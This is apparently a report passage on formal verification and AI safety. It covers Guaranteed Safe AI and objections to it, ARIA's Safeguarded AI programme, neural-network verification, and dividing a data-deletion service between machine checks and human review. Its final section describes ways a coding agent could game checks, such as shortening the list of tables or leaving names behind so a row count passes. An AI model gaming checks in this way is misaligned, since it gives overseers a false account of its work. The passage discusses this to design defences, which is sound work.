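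Lean checked the proofs about Cedar's formal model, and random tests compared that model with the Rust engine, but nobody has proved that the two agree on every input. The gateway checks each call, and a solver can check the rules for contradictions, but people decide what the rules should permit. In the Sapien tests, language models drafted the rules, and nobody reviewed them before the agents ran under them. Software and people determined which attacks those rules allowed. Dafny checked the one example of a proof-carrying completion, and the researchers read its code, but nobody checked the programs that might call it.

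## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about safety and alignment

A Cedar rule can stop an agent from paying a refund above $500, but it can't establish that the calls it permits are harmless. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proofs about an AI system's effects on the world rather than what its code computes. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. Testers may miss failures that attackers later find, and a system might recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

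### World model, safety specification and verifier

A *guaranteed safe* AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes how well the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

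In the formal definition, a policy π selects the system's actions based on its past observations and actions. The world model *m* gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification assigns the policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no accident happens. The verifier computes a range for that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the range lies within limits that people set in advance.

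Suppose an AI controls the pump of a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute, it decides whether to run the pump for the next minute.

- *World model:* the tank starts with at most 100 litres. Running the pump adds between 4 and 6 litres a minute, people draw between 0 and 3, and the sensor is accurate to within 1 litre.
- *Safety specification:* the tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- *Safeguard:* a simple gate refuses to run the pump when the sensor reads more than 93.

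The proof is an induction, like the one for a loop. If the gate blocks the pump, the level can't rise. If the pump runs, the true level beforehand is at most 94 litres, and adding 6 brings it to at most 100. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI decides. The proof doesn't require analysing the AI, because the gate checks every decision, much as Amazon's gateway checks tool calls. It also doesn't require explaining why people use water, only limits on how much they draw.

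The world model may be wrong, for example because a valve sticks open. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. If the model fails with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per minute, the tank has at least a 95.8% chance of lasting 30 days (43,200 minutes) without overflowing. Over a year, the guaranteed minimum drops to 59%. The value of ε has to come from measurements or engineering judgement, not from the proof.

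Getting from a water tank to "this AI system does no unacceptable harm" takes four premises:

1. People can specify harm precisely.
2. Somebody can model the relevant part of the world well enough.
3. People or AI systems can find the proofs.
4. The deployed system and its surroundings match the model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His essay and the debate it started contain most of the main objections.

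### Can people specify harm?

The tank's specification is weak, since an AI that never runs the pump satisfies it and leaves everyone without water. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a more general definition, in which an action causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the tank supplies a clinic, the AI leaves the pump off and the taps run dry. If the default is a normal water supply, the AI caused harm. If the default is what the clinic had before the pump was installed, which was no water, the outcome is no worse and so doesn't count as harm under the definition. Someone has to choose the default, and reasonable people may disagree about it. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

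A programmer can prove that a program never overflows a buffer, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But according to a commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the same program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Ruling this out is harder, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect, including bugs nobody has found.

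Defenders reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal target too, such as the reward that a developer trains a system to maximise.

The narrow specifications are a good answer for narrow risks. Other approaches share the problem, but that doesn't solve it. A vague definition of safety may also do more harm in a proof than in those approaches, because people are likely to read "guaranteed safe" as covering whatever they mean by safe.

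### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's main example is deciding whether a DNA sequence could harm people. He argues that a precise answer for a new virus would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single cell's life, and that cell was chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state is also a problem. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

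Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. He also argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. The first argument is much weaker than the second, because knowing the laws of physics does not make it feasible to calculate what a virus does to a person. Another commenter notes that engineers mostly rely on approximations they have checked against measurements.

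Dalrymple and colleagues have three further replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. As with the water users, it can allow a whole range of human behaviour instead of predicting one.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

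The last argument is weaker than it looks because a dangerous system only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a verifier needs a model that covers every harmful plan. And if the verifier's model allows a wide range of behaviour, the verifier may be unable to prove that any useful action is safe.

One defender objects that Dickson attacks a claim nobody made, because a synthesiser only has to refuse sequences that are known to be dangerous. That check doesn't require simulating a body, though it would miss a new pathogen. But Dickson's objection does apply to the agent that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose, which would verify, for *any* given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

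### Can anyone find the proofs?

Proofs about ordinary software used to take specialists years, and proving things about a neural network that controls a physical system is harder still. Ammann, who directs a British programme based on these ideas, concedes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, 2026).

Her alternative is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A classic example is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system, as energy does for a ball rolling in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle there. An AI can search for such a function, or train a neural network to serve as one, and a small trusted program can check it.

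Results from 2026 greatly strengthen this premise. In 2024, Omohundro relayed forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026. Claude has since written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, and such proofs keep getting cheaper. For software with a precise specification, finding the proof is often no longer the main obstacle.

The same results do little to support the other three premises. A language model that can prove anything provable about the tank still can't tell from the proof whether the pump really adds at most 6 litres a minute, or whether an overflow is the harm people care about. Dickson expected AI to help with proving and based his case on modelling and specification. AI now helps with modelling software, but the formal models that Specula's agents wrote still contained mistakes, and modelling software falls far short of modelling human biology.

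### Does the deployed system match the model?

Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the DNA synthesiser on the bench matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. Users of a chatbot on a company's servers can't inspect anything. He concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

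A correct proof about software may also cover only a small part of the risk. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to monitor the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over. For a self-driving car, the backup would need its own, less demanding specification, because switching off the controller in traffic is unsafe. Developers could also make guarantees expire unless renewed, and build hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

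These measures help, but each depends on its own assumptions. Suppose a monitor detects that the tank has gained 9 litres in a minute, when the world model allows at most 6. If the tank held 94 litres before, it has already overflowed. The gate would have needed a larger safety margin to prevent this, and an engineer can't choose that margin without knowing how wrong the world model can be.

### From memory safety to good intentions

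How much a proof can establish depends heavily on the property. These six run from the easiest to formalize to the hardest:

| Property | What a formal statement can require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program never reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it | Whether its results are right |
| Spending limit | Payments from this account never exceed $500 a month in total | Whether the purchases make sense, and payments by other routes |
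| No leak of secret data | Changing the secret never changes anything an outsider can observe | Which data is secret, and observations missing from the model, such as timing |
| Equal treatment | A chosen measure, such as the approval rate, is the same for every group | Which measure is fair |
| Truthfulness | Every answer follows from a given set of facts | Whether the facts are right, and whether a true answer misleads |
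| Good intentions | No generally accepted formal statement exists | Nearly everything |

The requirement for secret data is often too strict. A login page has to show whether a password guess was right, so an outsider can learn something about the password from each guess. A person therefore has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

Equal treatment has several precise definitions, but they can conflict. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in one group and 30 in the other would repay it. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 90 people. Its error rate would be zero for both groups, but its approval rates would be 60% and 30%. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to reject people who would repay or approve people who would not. A verifier can check for equal error rates or equal approval rates, but people have to choose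 which to require.

Truthfulness is harder because it depends on the world and on the listener. Dickson points out that an authentic photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Requiring an AI never to state what it believes to be false avoids modeling the world, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

Good intentions have no such definition, but a guarantee about outcomes may be possible without one. Even an AI that wanted to flood the building could not make the tank overflow, as long as it can act only through the gate and the world model is right. This is probably the approach's strongest attraction. The approach works best for systems that can affect the world in only a few simple ways, which excludes a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

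### What ARIA has funded and changed

The largest test of these ideas covered in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI can do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

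Early funding went to teams working on the mathematics of all three components. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists these teams, some of whose projects have closed. Their intended joint output is a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing down world models, specifications and certificates. A 2025 call offered £14.2 million for software to store and check them (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, 2025). In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop guarantees for particular applications (University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

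ARIA then changed course several times:

- In November 2025 it stopped a call for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary language models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The £18 million set aside for this went to tools for modelling and proof.
- Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.
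- ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and concluded that this was wrong.
- In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

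ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes an eight-week cycle. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one week, and both results help determine the next target. The attacks are necessary because, as ARIA acknowledges, the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit real ones, and the trusted base may rest on false assumptions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page reports that eight projects have received £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

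The move to cybersecurity makes sense given the four premises. A computer's possible behaviour is much easier to model than a patient's, and properties such as memory safety have precise definitions. Verified components on a crewed helicopter also withstood sustained attacks in an earlier American programme. But the new focus leaves out a lot. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on methods such as deceiving people or compromising suppliers. The hope in the 2024 paper was for guarantees about harm in general, and the programme page describes no AI system that has such a guarantee.

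### Proving properties of the neural network itself

The tank's gate works because it can detect an unsafe decision with a simple rule. No such rule exists for detecting when an image classifier has misclassified a stop sign, so a guarantee about the classifier has to be about the network itself.

Most work on this proves *local robustness*. The precondition describes all images that differ from one given image by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the postcondition requires the network to give all of them the same label. A proof covers every image in that range but no images outside it.

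The basic method is to calculate how far each value in the network can vary. Many networks use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges puts the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive at the same time. A better method bounds each term by a straight line. ReLU(*x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2, and these bounds add up to 1. When such bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0. With *k* undecided ReLUs there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

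α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, won the latest annual competition for such tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams took part, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, recorded a year earlier. They still call neural network verification an open problem.

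The competition allows six hours in total for each set of related problems, on machines whose graphics processors have at most 24 GB of memory. A language model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 GB even at one byte per parameter. With enough memory, a verifier would still need a postcondition to prove, and nobody has one for a helpful and harmless answer.

Rounding creates a further gap between model and system. Many tools assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round at every step. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could be counted as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's inputs to meet the limits exactly. The organisers run each counterexample on a reference implementation, but they accept a claim that a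 property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

### Compact proofs about a very small transformer

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy across all inputs. Robustness around one image is little evidence of how well a network performs overall. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

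There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and compute the exact accuracy. This is impossible for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that these networks attend far more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The proof can therefore check a much smaller set of inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

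| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's basic structure | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | about 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After that the guarantee weakens quickly, because the explanation isn't perfectly accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can also be used to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation allows a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

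The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is that unexplained errors add up. If ten parts each contribute an error of up to 0.1, independent errors would partly cancel and typically total about 0.3 or less. But unless a proof establishes how the errors combine, it must allow for a total of 1.0. Over many layers, such worst-case assumptions can make the guarantee useless even when the real errors are small.

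Proving a model's average accuracy also doesn't guarantee safety. A proved accuracy of 95% allows failures on 5% of inputs, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

Tegmark suggests replacing the neural network with a verified program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes extracting the algorithm that a network had learned for adding numbers, translating it into Python and proving it correct in Dafny for numbers of any size. He calls this a toy example, and nobody has found a compact program that does what a large language model does.

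In the robustness competition, tools searched for proofs and counterexamples and a computer tested the counterexamples, but nobody independently checked every claim that a property holds. For the small transformers, people proved that the methods give valid bounds, and a computer calculated the bounds. In Safeguarded AI, people choose the specifications and threat models, proof checkers are meant to check the proofs, and a red team is meant to attack the results. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI system does no unacceptable harm, and there is no agreed formal statement of what that would mean.

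## Dividing one task between machine checks and human judgement

Nobody is close to writing a specification that rules out all harm, but most software tasks require much less. They usually combine requirements that a machine can check with others that only a person can judge, and a team can separate the two kinds before an agent writes any code.

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to build a service that handles customers' deletion requests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their data deleted, and many companies struggle to honour it. In 2025, 764 organisations answered questions from 32 European privacy authorities about how they handle such requests (European Data Protection Board [EDPB], 2026). MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026) lists missing internal procedures, weak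 anonymisation, data left in backups and uncertainty about exceptions among the problems the authorities found. Few of these are coding mistakes, so correct code alone would not solve them.

### Six requirements and their checks

The shop's one-line request contains at least six smaller requirements:

| Requirement | Check | Reason for the choice | What a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code that reads a request never crashes or touches memory outside its buffer | Proof | Attackers choose the input, and the property is easy to state precisely | The theorem, including its limit on input size |
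| No row about the customer remains in the listed tables | Test, plus a count after each real deletion | The rule is exact, but a proof would need a formal model of the database software | The rule and the list of tables |
| Customers can delete only their own data, and only when logged in | Rule enforced at run time | It must hold for every request, including requests from code that somebody adds later | The rule, which takes a few lines |
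| The list covers all personal data | Person | Whether a column identifies someone depends on its meaning and on the law | Every column, with sample values |
| The shop keeps what the law requires it to keep | Person, here a lawyer | Exceptions need legal judgement | Each exception, with example customers |
| The reply tells the customer clearly what happened | Person | Only a reader can judge whether a true sentence misleads | The reply templates |

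The rule about rows needs care. If *c* is the customer, it has two parts:

- After the deletion, no row in a listed table belongs to *c*, unless an approved exception covers it.
- Every row that belongs to somebody else is the same as before.

Without the condition on other people's rows, a service that empties every table would pass. A property-based test can generate small databases with several customers, delete one customer and check both conditions. In real use, comparing the whole database before and after each request would take too long, but counting the rows that still belong to *c* is quick.

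The service should count after each table rather than once at the end, so that a failure shows which step went wrong. Le-Anh and colleagues recommend such intermediate checks. In their example, a program that merges overlapping intervals sorts them by end point instead of starting point. A check directly after the sort locates the fault, while a check on the final result would show only that a fault exists.

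Once a person has made a decision, a machine can often check that the software follows it. After the lawyer decides how many years the shop must keep invoices, a test can confirm that the service keeps those invoices and nothing else. People often misread formal rules, so the lawyer should also approve a few concrete cases, such as a customer whose only invoice expires tomorrow. If the service chooses a reply template according to what it deleted, a person has to read only the templates, whereas somebody would have to read every reply if a language model wrote them freely.

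### How the guarantees fit together

Each check covers one part of the task and relies on something outside that part. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes this explicit. Part *i* comes with an assumption *A*ᵢ and a guarantee *G*ᵢ, and its check establishes only

*A*ᵢ ⇒ *G*ᵢ,

meaning that the guarantee holds if the assumption does. Preconditions and postconditions are the same idea applied to a single function. To conclude that the whole service works, the team must *discharge* every assumption, either by deriving it from the guarantees of other parts or by giving a named person responsibility for it.

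| Part | Guarantees | Provided that | Who or what discharges this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request reader | It returns a customer number or an error, and never crashes | Requests are under 64 kB | The web server rejects larger ones |
| Access rule | The request comes from that customer | The login is genuine, and no other route leads to the deletion code | Tests of the login system, and an engineer who reviews the routes |
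| Deletion | Only excepted rows remain in the listed tables | The list is complete, and nothing writes new rows afterwards | The person who classifies the columns, and a lock on the account |
| Classification of columns | Every column the reviewer saw is correctly classified | The reviewer saw every column | Nobody |
| Legal exceptions | The shop keeps what it must | The dates on the invoices are right | The shop's accountant |
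| Reply | It matches what the service did | The record of the deletion is accurate | The count after each table |

The assumptions must not be circular. Suppose the request reader worked correctly only if the access rule had already removed malformed requests, while the access rule worked only if the reader had extracted the right customer number. Both statements could be true even if both parts failed. The simplest remedy is to order the parts and let each rely only on earlier ones. Here, the reader should handle any bytes below the size limit, and the access rule should run after it.

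### The table nobody listed

The column classification in this split relies on an unverified assumption. Suppose a reviewer classifies every column in January. In March, a developer adds a table of delivery notes, and a customer writes in one, "Leave it with my neighbour, I'm in hospital until Friday." In April, that customer asks for their data to be deleted.

The request reader works as proved, the access rule admits the right person, and the count finds no rows left in any listed table. The service replies that it has deleted the customer's data, but the note about the hospital is still stored. Every guarantee has held, since the reviewer classified every column that existed in January. A stronger proof or a better coding agent would not have helped, because nobody was responsible for noticing new tables.

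Facebook had the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. According to *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020), its developers were good at stating what users should be able to delete but less good at turning this into operations on particular data stores. The DELF framework has developers annotate their data instead of writing deletion code, and Facebook's *DELF* summary describes several checks that the framework runs on the result. DELF helped developers correct thousands of omissions and dozens of mistakes. It also helped them recover data in tens of incidents where the wrong data had been deleted. Such incidents are why the rule needs its condition about other people's rows.

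The shop can have a machine check most of the missing assumption. A database keeps a catalogue of its tables and columns. Before each release, a script can compare this catalogue with the reviewer's list and block the release if any column is unclassified. The reviewer then has to read only the new columns. The script cannot check backups, exported spreadsheets or the delivery company's copies, so a named person has to keep track of those.

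### Whether language models can write contracts that fit

A verifier reports when one function in a program does not guarantee what the next one requires, but no such tool checks whether a proof, a test and a lawyer's decision fit together. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a function `digitSum` that correctly adds up the digits of a number. Its contract, meaning its preconditions and postconditions, does not state that the result is non-negative, but the next function requires a non-negative input. The verifier Dafny uses only the contract of a called function, not its code, so it rejects the program even though both functions work.

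Xu and colleagues built 300 Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. They removed the contracts and had 13 language models write new ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, succeeded on 7% of the programs within eight attempts. The paper reports an average of 3.69%, but the scores it lists for the individual models average about 1.3%. In the 2026 conference version of *Local Success Does Not Compose*, which has 400 programs, the best language model solved 2% of the chains.

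On earlier benchmarks with single functions, language models had verified more than 58% of the programs. The programs in the new benchmark have 3.2 functions on average. If each function succeeded independently 58% of the time, a whole program would succeed with probability

0.58^3.2 ≈ 17%.

The measured rates are far lower, partly because the researchers picked unusually complex functions and partly because some contracts did not fit together. These mismatches and similar specification faults accounted for 39% of the 900 failures the researchers analysed.

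Xu and colleagues suspect that the architecture of language models has a fundamental limit, but the way they built their benchmark gives a reason to doubt this. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the original verified programs, working on one fragment at a time with up to ten rounds of refinement, and succeeded for 564 of 1,200 chains (47%). When it had to restore the contracts of 300 of those programs without this process, it succeeded for 3.3% in eight attempts. The tasks differ, because the model was also translating the code in the original work, but the gap suggests that the process matters a great deal.

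A later result strongly supports this. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, give every function in a C program its own agent. Each agent guesses the contracts of the functions it calls and starts proving straight away. When a guess turns out to be wrong, the agent has several options:

- If a called function promises too little, the agent asks that function's agent for a stronger postcondition.
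- If a called function requires too much, it asks for a weaker precondition.
- If neither is possible, it adds a precondition to its own function, which its callers must then satisfy.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a program of about 20,000 lines that reads X.509 certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. The program has 210 functions, with calls nested up to 16 deep. With Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 language model, the verifier proved all the runtime-error goals and 90.6% of the contract goals in under six hours. An earlier tool using the same language model proved 58.3% and 59.6%, respectively, in about 70 hours. On two smaller parts of the program, removing the ability to request changes reduced the share of proved contract goals from 99.7% to 81%.

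The result is still incomplete, because the contracts only had to be strong enough to rule out runtime errors, not to establish that the program accepts the right certificates. Even if every goal were proved, the proofs would rule out runtime errors only when the preconditions of the *entry functions*, those that no other function in the program calls, are satisfied. Each agent can pass an assumption up to the calling functions, but someone outside the program has to make sure that the entry functions' preconditions hold.

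Proofs about systems code have also become much easier to automate. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 verification tasks from nine Rust projects. This makes it more likely that the low scores on chained functions came from difficulty in writing contracts rather than in proving them.

Contracts in plain English are less dependable. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models looked for memory errors, either directly or by combining English summaries of each function. On 814 safe test programs, the summaries reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96 but raised those of a smaller Qwen model from 63 to 137. No verifier checks whether an English summary is true, so one wrong summary can cause errors in the analysis of every function that depends on it.

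### Tracing a failure to one requirement

When a large specification fails a test, it is often unclear which part to repair. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, describe VeriSpecGen, a method that keeps a link from each requirement to the tests and clauses that belong to it. One of their examples is a function that finds the most frequent element of a list:

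1. A language model splits the description into *atomic requirements*, each stating a single property. Here they are that the list is not empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and that a fixed rule decides ties.
2. It writes tests for each requirement, including wrong outputs and invalid inputs that the specification should reject. The system records which requirement each test belongs to.
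3. It writes a specification in Lean, with a separate clause for each requirement where possible.
4. Lean tries to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test. If Lean cannot decide, a language model judges that test.
5. When a test fails, the system looks up its requirement and asks the language model to repair the matching clause.

In the list [1, 2], both numbers occur once, so the tie rule allows only one of them as the answer. If the specification also accepts the other, the failed test points to the clause about ties, and the language model can leave the clause about frequency unchanged. Once all tests pass, the language model looks for further cases that might break the specification.

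On the Lean benchmark VERINA, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 59.0% of the specifications correctly in a single attempt, 73.8% with the tests but without the links or the split into requirements, and 86.6% with the full VeriSpecGen method. The links made a bigger difference for a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which scored 29.3% in a single attempt, 20.9% with unlinked tests and 50.3% with the full method. The smaller model apparently made its specifications worse when it was not told which part a failed test concerned.

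These tasks are single functions with fairly clear descriptions. The expected outputs came from a program written by a language model, so a misreading in that program could become part of the specification. A missing requirement is also hard to detect, because both the ordinary tests and the later search for difficult cases start from the list of requirements. If the list for the deletion service omitted other people's rows, no test would protect them. Somebody who knows the shop should therefore read the list, which is in plain English and much shorter than the specification.

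### Recording the split as an assurance argument

Safety engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power write down this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The more general terms *assurance argument* and *assurance case* also cover arguments whose main claim is about security or privacy.

The argument is a tree. At the top is the main claim, which the engineers divide into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also record the context in which each claim applies and the assumptions behind it. Part of the tree for the deletion service might read:

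- Claim: the service deletes a customer's personal data on request, except what the law requires the shop to keep.
  - Context: the current release, and customers in the EU.
  - Claim: only excepted rows remain in the listed tables.
    - Evidence: the property-based tests for this release, and the count after each deletion.
    - Assumption: nothing writes new rows afterwards. Discharged by the account lock.
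  - Claim: the list covers all personal data.
    - Evidence: the reviewer's signed classification of every column.
    - Assumption: the reviewer saw every column. Discharged by the catalogue check before each release.
    - Assumption: no copies exist outside the database. Responsible person: *not yet named*.

When the argument is written this way, an assumption that nobody has justified shows up as a blank entry. It is also easier to see what to recheck after a change. For example, a new table affects the classification but not the proof about the request reader, while a new compiler might affect that proof but not the lawyer's decision. The links that VeriSpecGen records could fill in some of these entries automatically.

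Because an assurance argument is not a proof, someone still has to judge whether the smaller claims together imply the main one, and a claim may be missing even when every entry in the tree is filled in. The argument can also go out of date as easily as the list of tables did. The engineers therefore need to connect it to the release process, so that a failed test or an expired review reopens the claim it supports.

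### Does optimizing for checks push errors elsewhere?

If an agent works hard to satisfy the machine checks, dividing a task this way might move its errors into the parts that only people can judge.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the computer scientist Jason Wei observes that some tasks, like sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. He argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have answers that everybody agrees on, and a machine can score many solutions quickly and with little noise, so that they can be ranked. Wei predicts that AI will be much better at checkable tasks than at others, a pattern he calls a "jagged edge". His conditions mostly hold for counting leftover rows but hardly at all for judging whether a reply misleads a grieving relative.

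Uneven ability means that the uncheckable parts improve more slowly than the checkable ones. Wei does not claim that errors are displaced, which would mean that the uncheckable parts get worse. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a batch of programs contains 20 faults, 10 of which the checks can detect, and an agent revises the programs until it has removed 9 of those 10. Of the 11 faults that remain, 10 are undetectable, so the undetectable share has risen from 50% to 91%. Their number is still 10, and it would have to rise for errors to have been displaced.

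Much of the evidence shows only the change in shares. While developing their own pipeline, Vempaty and colleagues found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted had no postcondition referring to the separate specification. One such component always returned zero, and its postcondition required only a result of at least zero. They added a check that rejects components without this link to the specification, but some verified programs still failed hidden tests. The new check could not detect the remaining faults, but this does not mean that it caused them.

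A few results from earlier sections do show software getting worse in some respect. The overly strict type checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested made a language model write fewer correct programs. In the Vero benchmark, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. The database that an agent rewrote for speed no longer stored arbitrary values. In the last two cases, the agent could improve its score by sacrificing a quality that was not checked.

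There is also good evidence that optimizing for one check can improve qualities that the check does not measure. VeriSpecGen had no access to the private tests used to grade its specifications, yet its scores on them rose by 27.6 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that test cases are effective at revealing weak postconditions when Dafny checks them against a specification without running the program. A proof and a set of tests from different sources can each catch errors that the other misses. Lahiri cites a study in which postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects.

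Results from training are mixed. Ye and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on records of successful work on specifications. Its score for writing Lean code, which the training had not included, rose from 25.3% to 35.4%, but its score on a test of competition mathematics fell from 60% to 40%. This is only indirect evidence about optimization, because the model learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward. A machine can also grade all of these abilities, so the results do not show what happens to qualities that need human judgement. None of these studies tested displacement directly, which would mean training two copies of a language model, one with stricter checks, and having people compare qualities such as clarity without knowing which copy produced which output.

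I think displacement is a real risk where an unchecked quality competes with a checked one, but the evidence does not show that it happens in general. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing good tests. The catalogue check does this for the deletion service by letting a script answer most of a question that had depended on someone's memory.

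The shop should look for ways the agent could pass a check by doing worse on something the check doesn't cover. An agent scored on leftover rows could shorten the list of tables. It could also replace the customer number in each row but leave the customer's name in the text, so that the count finds nothing. The shop should therefore not let the agent edit the list or the rule. Each month, a person should also pick a few deleted test customers and search every system for their names, which could expose both tricks as well as accidental omissions.

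In the repaired deletion service, machines would check the request reader, the access rule, the listed tables and the catalogue, while people would decide what counts as personal data, what the law exempts and how the reply should read. Nobody would check copies outside the database until the shop named someone to find them. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a verifier checked the contracts, but nobody established that the entry functions' preconditions hold in real use. For VeriSpecGen, Lean and a language model checked the specifications against tests, but no user confirmed that the lists of requirements were complete.
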